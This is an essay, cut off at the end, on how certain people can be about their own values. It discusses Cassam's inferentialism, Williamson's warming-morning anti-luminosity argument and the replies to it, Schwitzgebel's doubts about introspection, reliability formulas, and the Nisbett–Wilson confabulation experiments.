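# How certain self-knowledge can be, and what can stand in for introspection

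## What it would take to know one's own values rigorously

Philosophers usually use "self-knowledge" to mean knowledge of one's own mental states, such as sensations, thoughts, beliefs and desires. People mostly credit it to introspection, which means learning about one's own current or very recent mental states from the first-person position, without outside evidence such as an angry face in the mirror. Philosophers since Descartes have tended to stress how secure this knowledge is, while psychologists who tested it have tended to stress its failures. Values are a hard case for both groups because it isn't obvious how people could check whether they are right about what they value.

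Suppose a woman sincerely says that her family matters more to her than her career, but she works until eight most evenings and chooses client meetings over school concerts when they clash. Is she right about her own values?

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel discusses two verdicts on a nearly identical case in *Some Pragmatic Considerations Against Intellectualism about Belief* (2016). Intellectualists think that sincere endorsement is enough for belief, so on their view she believes that family is more important but fails to live up to it. Schwitzgebel's own view, which he develops in *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, is that someone who fully believes such a thing must also live that way. The two sides could agree about how she spends her time and when she feels guilty, yet still disagree about whether she believes it. Some of the difficulty is therefore verbal, and a definition removes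 that part. Here, a value is something a person cares about for its own sake, in a way that lasts and guides her choices and feelings. Her statement is then a claim about how she acts and feels over a long time, and it can be false even if she is sincere.

Her diary doesn't settle the question either, because people's conduct doesn't always match their values. The philosopher Quassim Cassam gives two examples in the chapter *Knowing Yourself* of his book *Self-Knowledge for Humans*. Friedrich Engels drank heavily and lived very well, yet it would be hard to argue that he wasn't a socialist. An instinctive racist may treat everyone impeccably while feeling moral solidarity only with people of his own race. The woman's late evenings might come from ambition, fear of her boss, or a mortgage on the house where her children live.

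### A feeling, a desire and a value

We can easily confuse her value with states of mind that are easier to know. One is a present feeling, such as her irritation when the phone rings during dinner, which may be gone in a minute. Another is a belief or a desire, such as wanting to become a partner in the firm. She can hold that desire for years, even while asleep or thinking about something else, but she can also drop it in an afternoon if the firm disappoints her. A value is more stable and affects more of what she feels and does. Svavarsdóttir (2020) describes valuing as an attitude that underlies motivational and emotional dispositions that persist across time and circumstances, along with dispositions to attend to the valued thing and to consider it when deliberating.

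According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010), philosophers call a process introspective only if, among other conditions, it concerns current or just-past mental life. You may be able to introspect your present attitude to an election, but not that you will feel depressed in November if your candidate loses. This limits what introspection can reveal about values, because a value consists largely of facts about what a person would feel or do in different situations, such as how she would feel if her son fell ill during a product launch, or what she would give up if her firm asked her to move abroad. Introspection can give her one sign of these facts, but she has to infer the rest. The same entry reports that philosophers of mind generally don't think people can directly introspect their character traits, and values seem more like traits than sensations in this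 respect.

Cassam (2015) calls the two ends of this range trivial and substantial self-knowledge. Trivial self-knowledge includes knowing that you believe you are wearing socks, or that London is your favourite city. Substantial self-knowledge is knowledge of your character, emotions, aptitudes and values, and of why you have the attitudes you have. Cassam gives ten marks of the substantial kind. You can be wrong about it, other people can challenge and correct you, and obstacles such as self-deception get in the way. It is connected with your picture of yourself, and it matters practically or morally. It takes effort and evidence, you reach it indirectly, and you generally can't get it by what Cassam calls the transparency method. Gertler's *Critical notice of Quassim Cassam, Self-Knowledge for Humans* explains that no single mark is necessary or sufficient, and that the more marks a piece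 of self-knowledge has, the more substantial it is.

The woman may be using the transparency method. When asked whether you believe it will rain, you normally think about the clouds and not about your mind, and your answer about the weather serves as your answer about your belief. On the version that Cassam attacks, a person finds out what attitude she has by working out which attitude her reasons support. If the woman is asked whether family matters more to her than her career, she may well consider whether it *ought* to matter more, conclude that of course it ought to, and report that, sincerely answering a different question. Cassam objects that people's attitudes often diverge from the ones their reasons support. If he is right, the method fails in just the cases where she would most like to use it.

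Cassam proposes inference instead. The woman has evidence that nobody else has: the dismay she feels when she pictures an empty seat at the concert, the thoughts that come to her on the train, and what she looks forward to. She interprets this evidence using some rough understanding of what valuing a family involves, and draws a conclusion. Her husband can draw a conclusion about her too, from what she says and does. On Cassam's account, they are both inferring, but from different evidence.

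Inner evidence can mislead as well. In an example Cassam takes from Proust, the narrator Marcel examines his heart, believes he has left nothing out, and concludes that he no longer loves Albertine. Then he hears that she has left, and he feels such anguish that he concludes he does love her. Martha Nussbaum reads the passage as showing that the suffering itself *is* the knowledge of his love. Cassam replies that people also feel anguish when they lose someone they merely depend on, so Marcel still has to interpret it. Cassam seems right. The woman who feels a pang at the missed concert, for example, might be feeling love for her daughter or embarrassment in front of the other parents.

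Gertler raises a good objection to the contrast between trivial and substantial self-knowledge. Cassam also argues that trivial self-knowledge is fallible and mostly inferential. A person can order chocolate ice cream, see it arrive, and realise that he wanted vanilla. If so, most of the ten marks fail to separate the two kinds. Gertler allows that one difference may survive, which is that a person's conception of herself is more likely to obstruct substantial self-knowledge. That difference is enough for the argument here. A mistake about wanting vanilla rarely threatens anyone's self-image, but the woman would be ashamed to discover that her career comes first, and that could bias how she weighs the evidence.

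### Kinds of privileged access

The traditional claims for introspection were far stronger than anything Cassam would accept. Suppose a person judges that she is in some mental state. The encyclopedia's entry on introspection distinguishes these claims:

- The judgement is infallible if, given that she makes it, it cannot be false.
- It is indubitable if, given that she makes it, she cannot doubt it.
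- It is incorrigible if, given that she makes it, nobody else can show it to be false.
- The state is self-intimating if she cannot be in it without judging that she is.

The last of these runs in the opposite direction from the others, from the state to the judgement. (A weaker relative, luminosity, requires only that she always be in a position to know about the state whenever she is in it.)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) gives a simple counterexample to the claim that people's beliefs about their own mental states are always true. Kate believes that she resents her mother because her therapist, whom she trusts, tells her so, but he is mistaken. A defender can restrict the claim to judgements that people reach by introspection alone, and then further to judgements about pains and other sensations. Each restriction makes the claim more plausible but less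 relevant to knowing one's own values.

Incorrigibility is more interesting here, because people's reports of their own attitudes come close to it in practice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is currently no workable measure of attitudes that philosophers generally regard as overriding a person's own report. If the woman insists that family comes first, nobody has an instrument to prove her wrong. But incorrigibility doesn't imply infallibility, because a judgement that nobody can refute may still be false. Hers can't be refuted mostly because the available instruments aren't good enough.

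The modest claim that remains is privileged access, which says that a person's way of knowing her own mind is better than anyone else's, or different in kind. Either can be true without the other. Crispin Wright offered the kaleidoscope as a picture of what self-knowledge is *not* like, but it seems about right for knowledge of one's own values. The person holding the kaleidoscope is the natural one to ask about the colours, but she may be colour-blind without knowing it, and friends who know how the toy works may be right that the pattern has six sides when she counts eight. Similarly, a person has a view of her own values that nobody else has, but how accurate that view is remains an empirical question.

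### Rigour and near-certainty

People who want to know their values "for sure" often want both rigour and near-certainty. Rigour means having a method stated clearly enough for someone else to follow, a known error rate, and a check by other people. Near-certainty means very high confidence that is also justified.

Rigor and certainty can each occur without the other. A weather service that forecasts a 70% chance of rain, and is right on about 70% of those days, is rigorous, but its forecast leaves people unsure whether it will rain. Someone with a crushing headache is arguably entitled to be nearly certain that she is in pain, though she followed no procedure and has no known error rate. Mere confidence is different from both, as Marcel was confident just before the news proved him wrong.

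Both aims require more than a correct belief. Hubacher Haerle, in *On Self-Knowledge of Motives*, proposes two necessary conditions for knowing why one acted. The belief must identify a factor that helped cause the action, and it must be true by more than luck. The second condition also applies to values. If the woman says that family comes first because everyone in her town says so, and it happens to be true of her, her belief is correct but isn't knowledge. She didn't reach it through a process that would have given a different answer if her values had been different.

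Near-certainty requires a long track record, if a track record is what it rests on. For her to be justifiably 99% sure, judgements like hers, reached in the same way, should be wrong no more than about once in a hundred. If the true error rate were exactly 1%, she would have about a 5% chance of making 300 independent judgements without a mistake (0.99 to the power 300 is about 0.05). It therefore takes roughly 300 correct judgements in a row to show, with the usual 95% confidence, that her error rate is below 1%. She doesn't have 300 deep values. She could reach that number by recording small predictions about herself and checking them, but someone who is excellent at predicting whether she'll enjoy a film might still be very bad at judging what she values in family and career.

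Rigour is more attainable than certainty. For example, it is useful to know that one's method for answering a certain kind of question about oneself is right roughly four times in five, even though that leaves a lot of doubt.

### The problem of the criterion

Measuring an error rate requires an independent standard for scoring answers as right or wrong, and such a standard is hard to find for values.

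Suppose a psychologist tests what a woman values and the result is "career", but she says "family". The test may be wrong, she may be wrong, or the two may measure different things. To decide, the psychologist needs a third source that is more trustworthy than either. If the test was validated by its agreement with what people say about their values, it gives weak grounds for rejecting what this woman says about hers. If it was validated by predicting choices, the meaning of those choices is open to dispute, as it was with Engels. A single choice may also have several motives. Hubacher Haerle criticizes what he calls the myth of the one true motive, the assumption that each action has a single real cause. The woman may stay late at work tonight both because she wants the promotion and because she wants to pay for her daughter's school, in which case the late evening is evidence that she values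 career and evidence that she values family.

The same circle appears elsewhere. Many of the experiments that claim to show people misjudging the *causes* of their attitudes rely on self-report to measure the attitudes, a problem the psychologist Daryl Bem criticised as early as 1967. In pain medicine, doctors generally don't treat any behavioural or physiological measure as overriding a patient's report of current pain. The philosopher Alvin Goldman describes the general task as calibrating introspection like an instrument, by finding the conditions under which it is reliable and the kinds of statement it is reliable for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy follows him in holding that the only way to do this is to use introspection and check whether the results fit with each other and with other evidence. Nobody has agreed on how much weight to give the other evidence. In 2007 the psychologist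 Russell Hurlburt and Schwitzgebel published a joint study of one volunteer, who wore a beeper and noted her thoughts and feelings each time it sounded. Hurlburt started out optimistic about introspection and Schwitzgebel sceptical. After discussing her reports at length, they still disagreed about how reliable introspection is.

Even a careful method can end in deadlock without an agreed criterion, as the early history of psychology shows. In the second half of the nineteenth century, Wilhelm Wundt and others made trained introspection a laboratory technique. Wundt reportedly gave no credit to observers with fewer than 50,000 practice trials, though the figure comes from a history Edwin Boring wrote in 1953. Edward Titchener, a leading American practitioner, wrote a training manual of some 1,600 pages. Trained observers did agree on questions such as how faint a stimulus a person can detect,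 where the experimenter could control and vary the stimulus. But observers in different laboratories kept disagreeing about the structure of emotion and whether thought can occur without mental images, and no outside fact could settle who was right. By the 1910s, John B. Watson and other behaviourists were citing these deadlocks as a reason to drop introspection and study the relation between stimulus and response.

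Watson's conclusion was too sweeping, because a report sometimes implies something an experimenter can check. In a 1978 study, Hamilton and Sanford showed people pairs of letters, such as M and O or R and P, and asked whether each pair was in alphabetical order. Afterwards the participants described how they had reached their answers. When they said the answer had come automatically, their responses had been fast regardless of how far apart the letters were. When they said they had run through part of the alphabet, their responses had taken longer the longer the stretch they reported. Response times are only indirect evidence of what people were thinking, but it would be a strange coincidence if invented reports matched them this well.

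The woman's claim has implications of this sort too. If family does come first, then she should turn down a transfer abroad when no money is at stake, a missed birthday should bother her a month later more than a lost client does, and her hours should fall once she has paid off the mortgage. Each result could be explained some other way, but the explanations would differ, and it gets harder to believe all of them together. Such convergence is probably the best available answer to the problem of the criterion, although it supports her claim only by degrees and doesn't provide a master standard.

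### Reliability, validity and two formulas

Psychologists distinguish a measurement's reliability from its validity. Reliability, scored from 0 to 1, is how consistently it gives the same result when repeated. Validity is how well it measures what it is meant to measure. A bathroom scale that reads three kilos too high every morning is reliable but inaccurate.

Reliability determines how seriously to take a single score. The standard model treats each observed score as a true score plus random error, and defines reliability as the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from variation in true scores. The remaining share, 1 − reliability, is error. Taking the square root to get back to the units of the scale gives the standard error of measurement:

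standard error = SD × √(1 − reliability)

The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely scores spread across people. For a questionnaire with an SD of 10 and a reliability of 0.9, which is good for psychology, the standard error is 10 × √0.1, or about 3.2 points. A 95% band extends about twice that far in each direction, or roughly ±6 points.

Suppose the woman scores 60 for family and 54 for career on two scales of this quality. Both scores contain error, and if the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is 3.2 × √2, or about 4.5 points. The band around her six-point gap is therefore nearly ±9, so the gap is compatible with no real difference, or with a small one in favor of career. The formula also assumes that everyone answers with the same amount of random error. Hers may be larger or smaller than average, and she would have to take the questionnaire several times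 to find out.

The other formula concerns comparisons between two measures, such as a self-report and a friend's rating. Random error in either of them hides part of the relation between the things they measure:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation. If the true correlation between two things is 0.6 and the reliabilities of their measures are 0.8 and 0.5, the expected observed correlation is 0.6 × √(0.8 × 0.5), or about 0.38. Even if the two measures tracked exactly the same thing, their expected correlation would be only about 0.63. So when self-reports correlate weakly with another measure, people may know themselves badly, or the other measure may be noisy. Researchers can't tell which without knowing both reliabilities.

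Both formulas account only for random error. Suppose the woman rates family ten points too high every time because she would be ashamed to rate it lower. Her answers will agree from month to month, so the reliability will be high and the band narrow, but the band will be centered on the wrong number. Someone could find the error only by comparing her answers with another kind of evidence.

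## Whether present feelings can be known for certain: the warming morning

Measurement errors would matter less if people could be certain of at least some judgements about their own minds. Present feelings are the best candidates. A person seems to be directly aware of her own headache, so if she can't be certain about that, she has little hope of being certain about her values.

Descartes gave the most famous argument for this kind of certainty, the *cogito* ("I think, therefore I am"). He imagined a supremely powerful evil genius who controls his thoughts and tries to deceive him, even about whether an external world exists. On the standard interpretation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person who attends carefully to her own thoughts can still be certain that she is thinking, and therefore that she exists. The genius can't deceive her about this, because he has to give her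 thoughts in order to deceive her.

The *cogito* establishes only that she is thinking, not whether her thoughts are true, what she was thinking an hour ago, or what she cares about. Descartes wrote in 1644 that people can also perceive their sensations, emotions and appetites clearly, but only if they take great care to judge no more than what they are inwardly aware of. He called this "a very difficult rule to observe".

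### Judgements that contain the experience

Several contemporary philosophers think that people can sometimes follow Descartes' rule. Gertler (2012), in *Renewed Acquaintance*, gives the example of gently pinching yourself and attending to the sensation, which teaches you something about your current experience. By contrast, when you see a table, light reflected off it strikes your retina and causes a visual experience, and you then judge that there is a table. You can doubt that judgement because something else might have caused the same experience. With the pinch, Gertler argues, the link between the experience and the judgement isn't merely causal, because the experience itself supplies part of the judgement's content. A rough comparison is a paint card with the words "this colour" next to a dab of the paint. The words can't be wrong about the colour, because they refer to the colour of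 the dab.

Other philosophers describe the link differently. Gertler reports that David Chalmers thinks the experience directly constitutes the judgement's content. Terry Horgan and Uriah Kriegel, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, hold that having an experience already involves being aware of it, so forming a belief about it may take little more than a shift of attention.

A judgement that contains the experience it describes has to be true, but that doesn't make it knowledge. Suppose an evil genius makes you judge that an evil genius controls your thoughts. Your judgement is true, and the fact that makes it true also caused it, but you don't know it, because you have no good reason to believe it. Gertler therefore adds two conditions about justification. The judgement's justification must depend only on the person's conscious states at that moment, and the judgement must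 be more strongly justified than any empirical judgement that lacks these features.

Gertler claims only that some introspective judgements meet the conditions, perhaps rarely and perhaps only for a narrow class of states. It doesn't follow that these judgements are absolutely certain, or that people can introspect every experience they have. The claim could be true even if some people never make such a judgement.

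The judgements also contain very little information. The safest one is something like "I am having *this* experience now", where "this" picks out the sensation by attention alone. It leaves out what caused the sensation, whether it is stronger than yesterday's, and how long it will last. Gertler wants to include judgements such as "I'm experiencing pain", which are slightly more informative because they put the sensation in a category. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Crispin Wright's objection to infallibility, which is that a person only really applies a concept if they could apply it wrongly. If Wright is right, the possibility of error is part of what makes "I'm experiencing pain" informative, and "I am having this" is safe largely because it has almost no content.

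Most people would say that someone who feels cold can always tell that he does if he thinks about it. The best-known argument against this concerns the border between feeling cold and not feeling cold.

### Four claims that can't all be true

The Oxford philosopher Timothy Williamson published the paper *Cognitive homelessness* in 1996. He describes a constant temptation in philosophy to believe in a "cognitive home", a realm where nothing is hidden from us, which Descartes located in one's own mind. In his book *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Williamson argues that there is no such home. He argues against luminosity, the claim that a person in a given condition is always in a position to know that she is in it. A person is in a position to know something when nothing prevents her from knowing it. If she has also done what she can to decide the question, she knows.

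Imagine a man who wakes at dawn feeling freezing. He warms up very slowly and feels hot by noon. All morning he does nothing but attend to whether he feels cold, so if he is ever in a position to know that he does, he knows it. The change is so gradual that he notices no difference from one millisecond to the next. If dawn comes at six o'clock, the morning contains 21.6 million such steps. Srinivasan (2013), in *Are We Luminous?*, sets out the argument as a conflict between four claims:

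- Luminosity: whenever he feels cold, he knows that he feels cold.
- Margin for error: if he knows at one moment that he feels cold, then he still feels cold a millisecond later.
- At dawn he feels cold.
- At noon he doesn't feel cold.

He feels cold at dawn, so by luminosity he knows it. Since he knows it, the margin for error implies that he still feels cold one millisecond later. By luminosity he knows that too, so he also feels cold two milliseconds after dawn. After 21.6 million rounds of this reasoning, it follows that he feels cold at noon, but he doesn't.

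The claims about dawn and noon are part of the story, so we must reject either luminosity or the margin for error. Williamson rejects luminosity. If he is right, there is at least one moment in the morning when the man feels cold and is paying as much attention as he can, but still doesn't know that he feels cold.

The argument resembles the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, so that a single grain ends up counting as a heap. The equivalent premise here, that anyone who feels cold still feels cold a millisecond later, is false at some point in the morning, or at least not perfectly true. The margin-for-error premise is weaker, because it applies only when the man *knows* that he feels cold. Srinivasan also shows that the argument doesn't depend on the vagueness of the word "cold". We could stipulate that he feels cold if and only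 if his sensation has an intensity of at least 100 units. He would then stop feeling cold as soon as the intensity fell below 100, and his beliefs would still have to change at exactly that point.

### Why knowledge might need a margin

Williamson supports the margin for error with the idea that knowledge must be safe from error. Srinivasan gives the example of someone who looks out of the window, sees what looks like rain, and believes that it is raining. It is raining, but she is seeing an image of rain projected by a screen that a prankster has put outside the window. Her belief is true, yet she doesn't know that it is raining, because she would have believed it even if the rain had stopped a moment before. Under this condition, which Srinivasan calls belief-safety, a person knows something only if it is true in all sufficiently similar cases in which she believes it.

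Belief-safety does not by itself imply the margin for error. It rules out only nearby false *beliefs*, and the man might stop believing that he feels cold in the same millisecond that he stops feeling cold. He would then have no false belief about feeling cold all morning.

Srinivasan fills the gap by assuming that people who believe something in one situation tend to believe it in very similar ones. For example, someone who looks at a jar of 1,000 marbles and believes that it holds a lot of marbles is disposed to believe the same of a jar holding 999. So even if the man's belief that he feels cold happens to stop at the right millisecond, it could easily have lasted one millisecond longer. In that very similar case, he would still believe that he felt cold when he had just stopped feeling cold. That possible error makes his belief at the last cold moment unsafe, just as the screen makes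 the belief about rain unsafe.

### Whether feeling and belief can come apart

Berker (2008), in *Luminosity Regained*, objects that Williamson assumes someone can believe he feels cold when he doesn't. Many defenders of luminosity think this is impossible, at least after careful reflection. Weatherson's *Luminous Margins* (2004) considers the possibility that a single brain state is both the feeling of cold and the belief that one feels cold. Berker needs only a weaker connection. Suppose that, once the man has done everything he can to decide whether he feels cold, he believes he does only if he really does. Then the similar morning that Srinivasan describes, on which the belief outlasts the feeling, is impossible, and the belief is safe up to the last cold moment.

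Berker accepts that an argument like Williamson's works for the temperature outdoors. If a man's belief that it is below a certain temperature stopped at the exact instant it became false, that would be luck, since nobody senses air temperature so precisely. A defender of luminosity says the match isn't luck when the man's belief is about his own feelings, because the belief and the feeling are partly the same thing.

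To make such a connection plausible, Berker uses an example from Ernest Sosa. Sosa imagines a man whose beliefs bear no relation to his experiences. He believes he has a splitting headache when he has none, and that he has a piece of black coal before him when his visual experience is of a white snowball. Berker doubts that such a being is possible. This does suggest that experiences and beliefs can't be completely unrelated. But, as Berker admits, it falls far short of showing that careful reflection never leads to an error, even of a millisecond.

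Srinivasan grants the connection for the sake of argument and turns to Williamson's stronger version of safety, confidence-safety. Under this condition, a person knows something only if it is also true in very similar cases in which she is slightly less confident of it. Confidence here means how far a person relies on a claim when deciding what to do, such as whether to fetch a blanket. The man's confidence that he feels cold fades gradually. Suppose he counts as believing it when he is more than 80% confident, and that his belief and his feeling end together. A millisecond after the last cold moment, he no longer believes that he feels cold, but he is still very nearly 80% confident that he does, which is false. Confidence-safety therefore implies that he didn't know he felt cold a millisecond earlier.

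Berker argues that confidence-safety is too strict, using an example that measures felt cold in an imaginary unit called the freezon. Over the morning the man's feeling falls from 50 freezons to −50, and his confidence that he feels cold falls in step with it from 100% to 0%. He feels cold when the feeling is above 30 freezons, and he believes he feels cold when his confidence is above 80%. His confidence is 80% at exactly 30 freezons, so his belief is never wrong. Berker thinks it would be daft to call such a belief unreliable, because it seems as reliable as a belief could be.

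Srinivasan answers that the man with the freezons is a poor judge in the same way as Henry, a man who watches glasses fill with water. Henry's confidence that a glass is at least half full equals the fraction of the glass that is full. When it is only a fifth full, he is still 20% confident that it is at least half full, although anybody can see that it isn't.

Srinivasan imagines a better judge, Henrietta, who watches glasses drain. Her confidence that a glass is half empty stays near zero until just before it is true, then climbs steeply to 80%, her threshold for belief, at the halfway point. But when the glass is 49% empty, she is already 79% confident of a falsehood. If several of her decisions depended on whether the glass was half empty, we could expect her to act on the falsehood in some of them. Srinivasan also imagines a woman looking at two rows of apparent barns, of which the front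 row is real and the back row is fake. She is 70% confident that the front row is a row of barns and 69% confident that the back row is. If her threshold for belief is 70%, all her beliefs about the rows are true, but it is odd to say that she knows the front row is a row of barns.

The barn case gives some support to confidence-safety, but Berker offers a reasonable comparison against it. Suppose an engineer builds a light that turns red when a room gets too hot. No real light changes colour instantly at the exact threshold, yet we would rightly rely on this one, and Berker asks why we should demand more of a person. Srinivasan replies that confidence-safety doesn't require perfection. Even Henry sometimes knows that his glass is at least half full, and fails to know it only when the water is near the middle.

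This dispute about the word "know" matters less if the question is whether people can be nearly certain. On both accounts the man is only about 80% confident at the last cold moment, which is not near-certainty. To be nearly certain whenever he feels cold, and never when he doesn't, his confidence would have to drop sharply at the exact moment he stops feeling cold. Srinivasan allows that a creature whose confidence dropped this way could have luminous feelings, but both philosophers note that physical systems rarely change so abruptly.

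A defender of luminosity can still say that feeling cold consists in judging, after reflection, that one feels cold, so there is no separate fact for the judgement to miss. On that view, self-knowledge isn't an achievement and doesn't have to meet the usual standards for knowledge. Examples about glasses and barns can't refute this view, but it leaves a person who wants to check her self-knowledge with no separate fact to check it against.

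### Knowing what one believes

Beliefs may be a better case for luminosity than feelings. De Rizzo (2025), in *Luminous, Ergo Bright Beliefs*, considers how the warming morning argument applies to the man's *belief* that he feels cold. He has the belief at dawn and has lost it by noon, so the same reasoning seems to show that at some moment he has the belief without being in a position to know that he has it.

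De Rizzo resists this conclusion by looking at how people find out what they believe. If they use the transparency method, their confidence that they believe it will rain depends directly on their confidence that it will rain. De Rizzo describes two ways this dependence might work.

Your confidence that you believe something might jump from zero to full when your confidence in the thing itself passes a certain threshold. De Rizzo imagines a slim man in a good suit walking towards you in Oxford. You don't recognise him for a while, and then it strikes you that he is Timothy Williamson. If confidence jumps like this, there is no similar case in which you are almost as confident that you believe something but wrong, and the argument fails.

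The other possibility is a mirror, where your confidence that you believe something always equals your confidence in the thing itself. De Rizzo compares this to a display of the reading from a thermometer in slowly warming water. The display changes with the reading, so it would be strange to call the display unreliable because the reading was different a moment ago.

Neither possibility seems to describe people in general. The jump fits recognising a face well, but a man who is slowly losing trust in his business partner may spend months unsure whether he still trusts him. The mirror can imply too much doubt. If you are 50% confident that it will rain, it implies that you are 50% confident that you believe it will rain, but you may know perfectly well that you have no view either way.

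De Rizzo also points to experiments in which people make visual judgements and then rate their confidence in them. Their confidence tends to be higher when they are right, but it is far from matching their accuracy exactly at every level, and De Rizzo treats this as indirect support at best. His paper shows that Williamson's argument doesn't automatically carry over to belief, because whether it works depends on how people form beliefs about their own beliefs. The paper leaves open whether people always know what they believe.

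### What the argument leaves standing

Even if Williamson is right, the man knows that he feels cold for much of the morning. At dawn he is freezing, and he is freezing in every very similar case too, so his belief that he feels cold is safe. He feels cold without knowing it only near the border between feeling cold and not feeling cold, in what Srinivasan calls liminal cases. The argument proves that there is at least one such moment among the 21.6 million, but it doesn't establish how many more there are. The number depends on how similar two cases have to be before an error in one counts against knowledge in the other.

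Such borders are common, however. A severe pain can fade until it is gone, and a person's eyesight can blur until it no longer looks to her as if there is a computer on the desk. Near the border, a careful person could be in either condition without knowing it. Williamson's argument is therefore a good reason to give up the claim that people *always* know how they feel, though it gives little reason to distrust someone who says she has a severe toothache.

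The argument also doesn't apply to justified belief. Berker points out that people can be justified in believing something false, as when you reasonably believe that a book is on your desk at home but a burglar has just taken it. So justification doesn't require the same safety from error that knowledge does. Perhaps whenever the man feels cold he is in a position to believe it with good reason, even if he isn't always in a position to know it.

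### Mistakes in plain cases

Schwitzgebel raises a different objection to introspection, one that would undermine it much more if correct. In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2008), he argues that people often make large mistakes about their current experience, even in calm conditions and when the case is not borderline. This is an empirical claim, separate from the claim that people misjudge the causes of their choices.

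One of his examples is visual experience. Many people say that they see a broad area in front of them clearly, with blur only towards the edges. To test this, a person can stare at a point straight ahead, hold a playing card they haven't looked at out to the side at arm's length, and move it slowly towards the centre. Most people are surprised by how close the card has to come before they can name it. The region of sharp vision is tiny, and people have seen this way all their lives without noticing.

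In the other example, Schwitzgebel's wife tells him that he seems angry about having to do the dishes again. He sincerely examines himself to check whether she is right and finds no anger. He thinks that in cases like this he is usually wrong, and that his wife can judge his mood better from his face than he can by introspection.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Schwitzgebel's suspicion that people's judgements about the world largely drive their judgements about their experience. That would explain why you mistakenly report a clear visual field. The room itself is sharp and detailed, and any part of it becomes clear as soon as you look at it.

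The best reply is that these mistakes go beyond the narrow judgements that Gertler defends. The statement about vision generalises about a whole visual field and probably draws on memories of many glances. People also discover the mistake by attending to their experience again under better conditions, so the correction relies on introspection. In the dishes example, anger includes a clenched jaw and a readiness to snap as well as a feeling, so Schwitzgebel could be right about what he felt at the sink but wrong that he wasn't angry. Gertler compares introspection to arithmetic. People make careless mistakes in sums and see the results they expect, but this doesn't show that careful reasoning is a bad way of doing mathematics.

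This reply protects the acquaintance view, but people seldom want to know merely that they are having *this* sensation. They want to know whether they are angry, enjoying the party, or nervous about the interview, and Schwitzgebel's doubts are most convincing on these questions. His examples don't give an error rate, though, and introspection may well be better at some tasks than at others. The philosopher Maja Spener, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, distinguishes deliberate attention to an experience, passive awareness of it, and later recollection of it. She argues that each has its own strengths and weaknesses, and that we have to assess reliability case by case.

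### What follows for values

If all these criticisms fail and people can be certain of their present feelings, the woman who says that her family comes first would gain certainty about the pang she feels when she misses the concert, but not about her values. The pang can be part of her judgement about it, but what she would do in situations that haven't arisen can't be part of any judgement she makes today.

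Values also come in degrees and change slowly, so they have borders like the one in the warming morning. Suppose her career really did come first at thirty, and her family comes first by fifty. If the change was spread over those twenty years, or about a thousand weeks, one week would be almost exactly like the next around the time her family overtook her career. Her beliefs about herself would probably stay the same for some time afterward. She could be wrong for years, while the man by the window may be unsure for only a few minutes, because her evidence about what she values is far less precise than his evidence about whether he is cold.

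Berker's defence doesn't help her. Feeling cold and believing that one feels cold are plausibly so closely connected that, after careful reflection, the belief can't be false, but no amount of reflection in a single evening guarantees how she will choose and feel over the years. De Rizzo's defence, if it works, would give her certainty only about what she *believes*. She could be certain that she believes her family comes first and still be wrong about whether it does.

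## Whether people know why they choose: stockings, swapped photographs and rental homes

To decide whether her family really comes first, the woman would probably ask herself why she stayed at the office last Tuesday and treat the answer as evidence of what she cares about. That works only if people can tell why they acted as they did. In a very influential 1977 paper, two psychologists argued that people often can't. More recent experiments have found some choices that people explain remarkably well.

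### Four identical pairs of stockings

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct introspective access to their higher mental processes, including those behind judgements and choices. In some of the experiments, participants were unaware of a stimulus that had influenced them or of how they had responded to it, but in the most famous one they could see all the stimuli.

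Researchers asked passers-by in a shopping centre to judge four pairs of nylon stockings, which were in fact identical. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by about four to one, according to PsyBlog's *What We Don’t Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People*. When asked why, they gave all sorts of reasons, but nobody mentioned position, and when asked about it directly, virtually everybody denied that it had mattered, according to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare.

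Psychologists call this confabulation, a sincere explanation of one's own conduct that doesn't match its actual cause. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain a choice by working out what would plausibly make someone choose that way, rather than by observing the cause. To do this, people use theories about causes that most of their culture shares. Softness is a plausible reason to prefer a pair of stockings, unlike its position on the right.

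On this account, people's explanations are accurate whenever the shared theory happens to be right. A man who says he is irritable because he slept badly may well be right, but a stranger who knew about the bad night would have said the same. To show introspection, a person's explanations therefore have to be more accurate than those of an outsider with the same public information.

The stocking experiment proves less than it seems to. Position clearly affected the shoppers as a group, but nobody knows which shoppers it affected. Suppose, for illustration, that the four pairs got 10, 20, 30 and 40 of every hundred choices from left to right. Without any effect of position, each would have got about 25. Position need only have changed the choices of 20 shoppers in a hundred to produce that difference, so the other 80 could have been right to deny that it affected them.

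Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, found a more striking influence that raises the same difficulty. They filmed two interviews with a college instructor who had a European accent, and he acted warm in one and cold in the other. People who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, while those who saw the cold version found them irritating. But each participant saw only one version, so none could make the comparison that revealed the effect.

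To know that the speaker's warmth made his accent pleasant, a viewer has to know how the accent would have struck her if he had been cold, and she can't find that out by looking inward. Nisbett and Wilson could reply that someone who directly observed the causes of her judgement wouldn't need this comparison. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks people can observe causes in this way, but that view was never very plausible.

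It is also unclear whether position, which the shoppers didn't mention, was their reason for choosing. Suppose a shopper handles the pairs from left to right, and the last one feels softest to her. "It felt softer" is then a true report of the impression that made her choose, even though the stockings were no softer, and position only helped produce that impression. Position also doesn't have one fixed effect. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* lists earlier experiments in which people preferred the middle of a row of items such as highlighter pens, chairs and chewing gum. This fits the idea that position affects choices through the way people look over the options.

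Finally, the pairs of stockings were identical, so the choice had to depend on something trivial. Position might not have mattered much if one pair had been full of holes.

### The wrong photograph

In 2005 the psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues published an experiment that avoids the problem of comparing groups, because a single participant's explanation can be plainly wrong. A participant looks at two faces and picks the more attractive one. The experimenter then shows the chosen face and asks for the reason, but on some trials secretly shows the rejected face instead.

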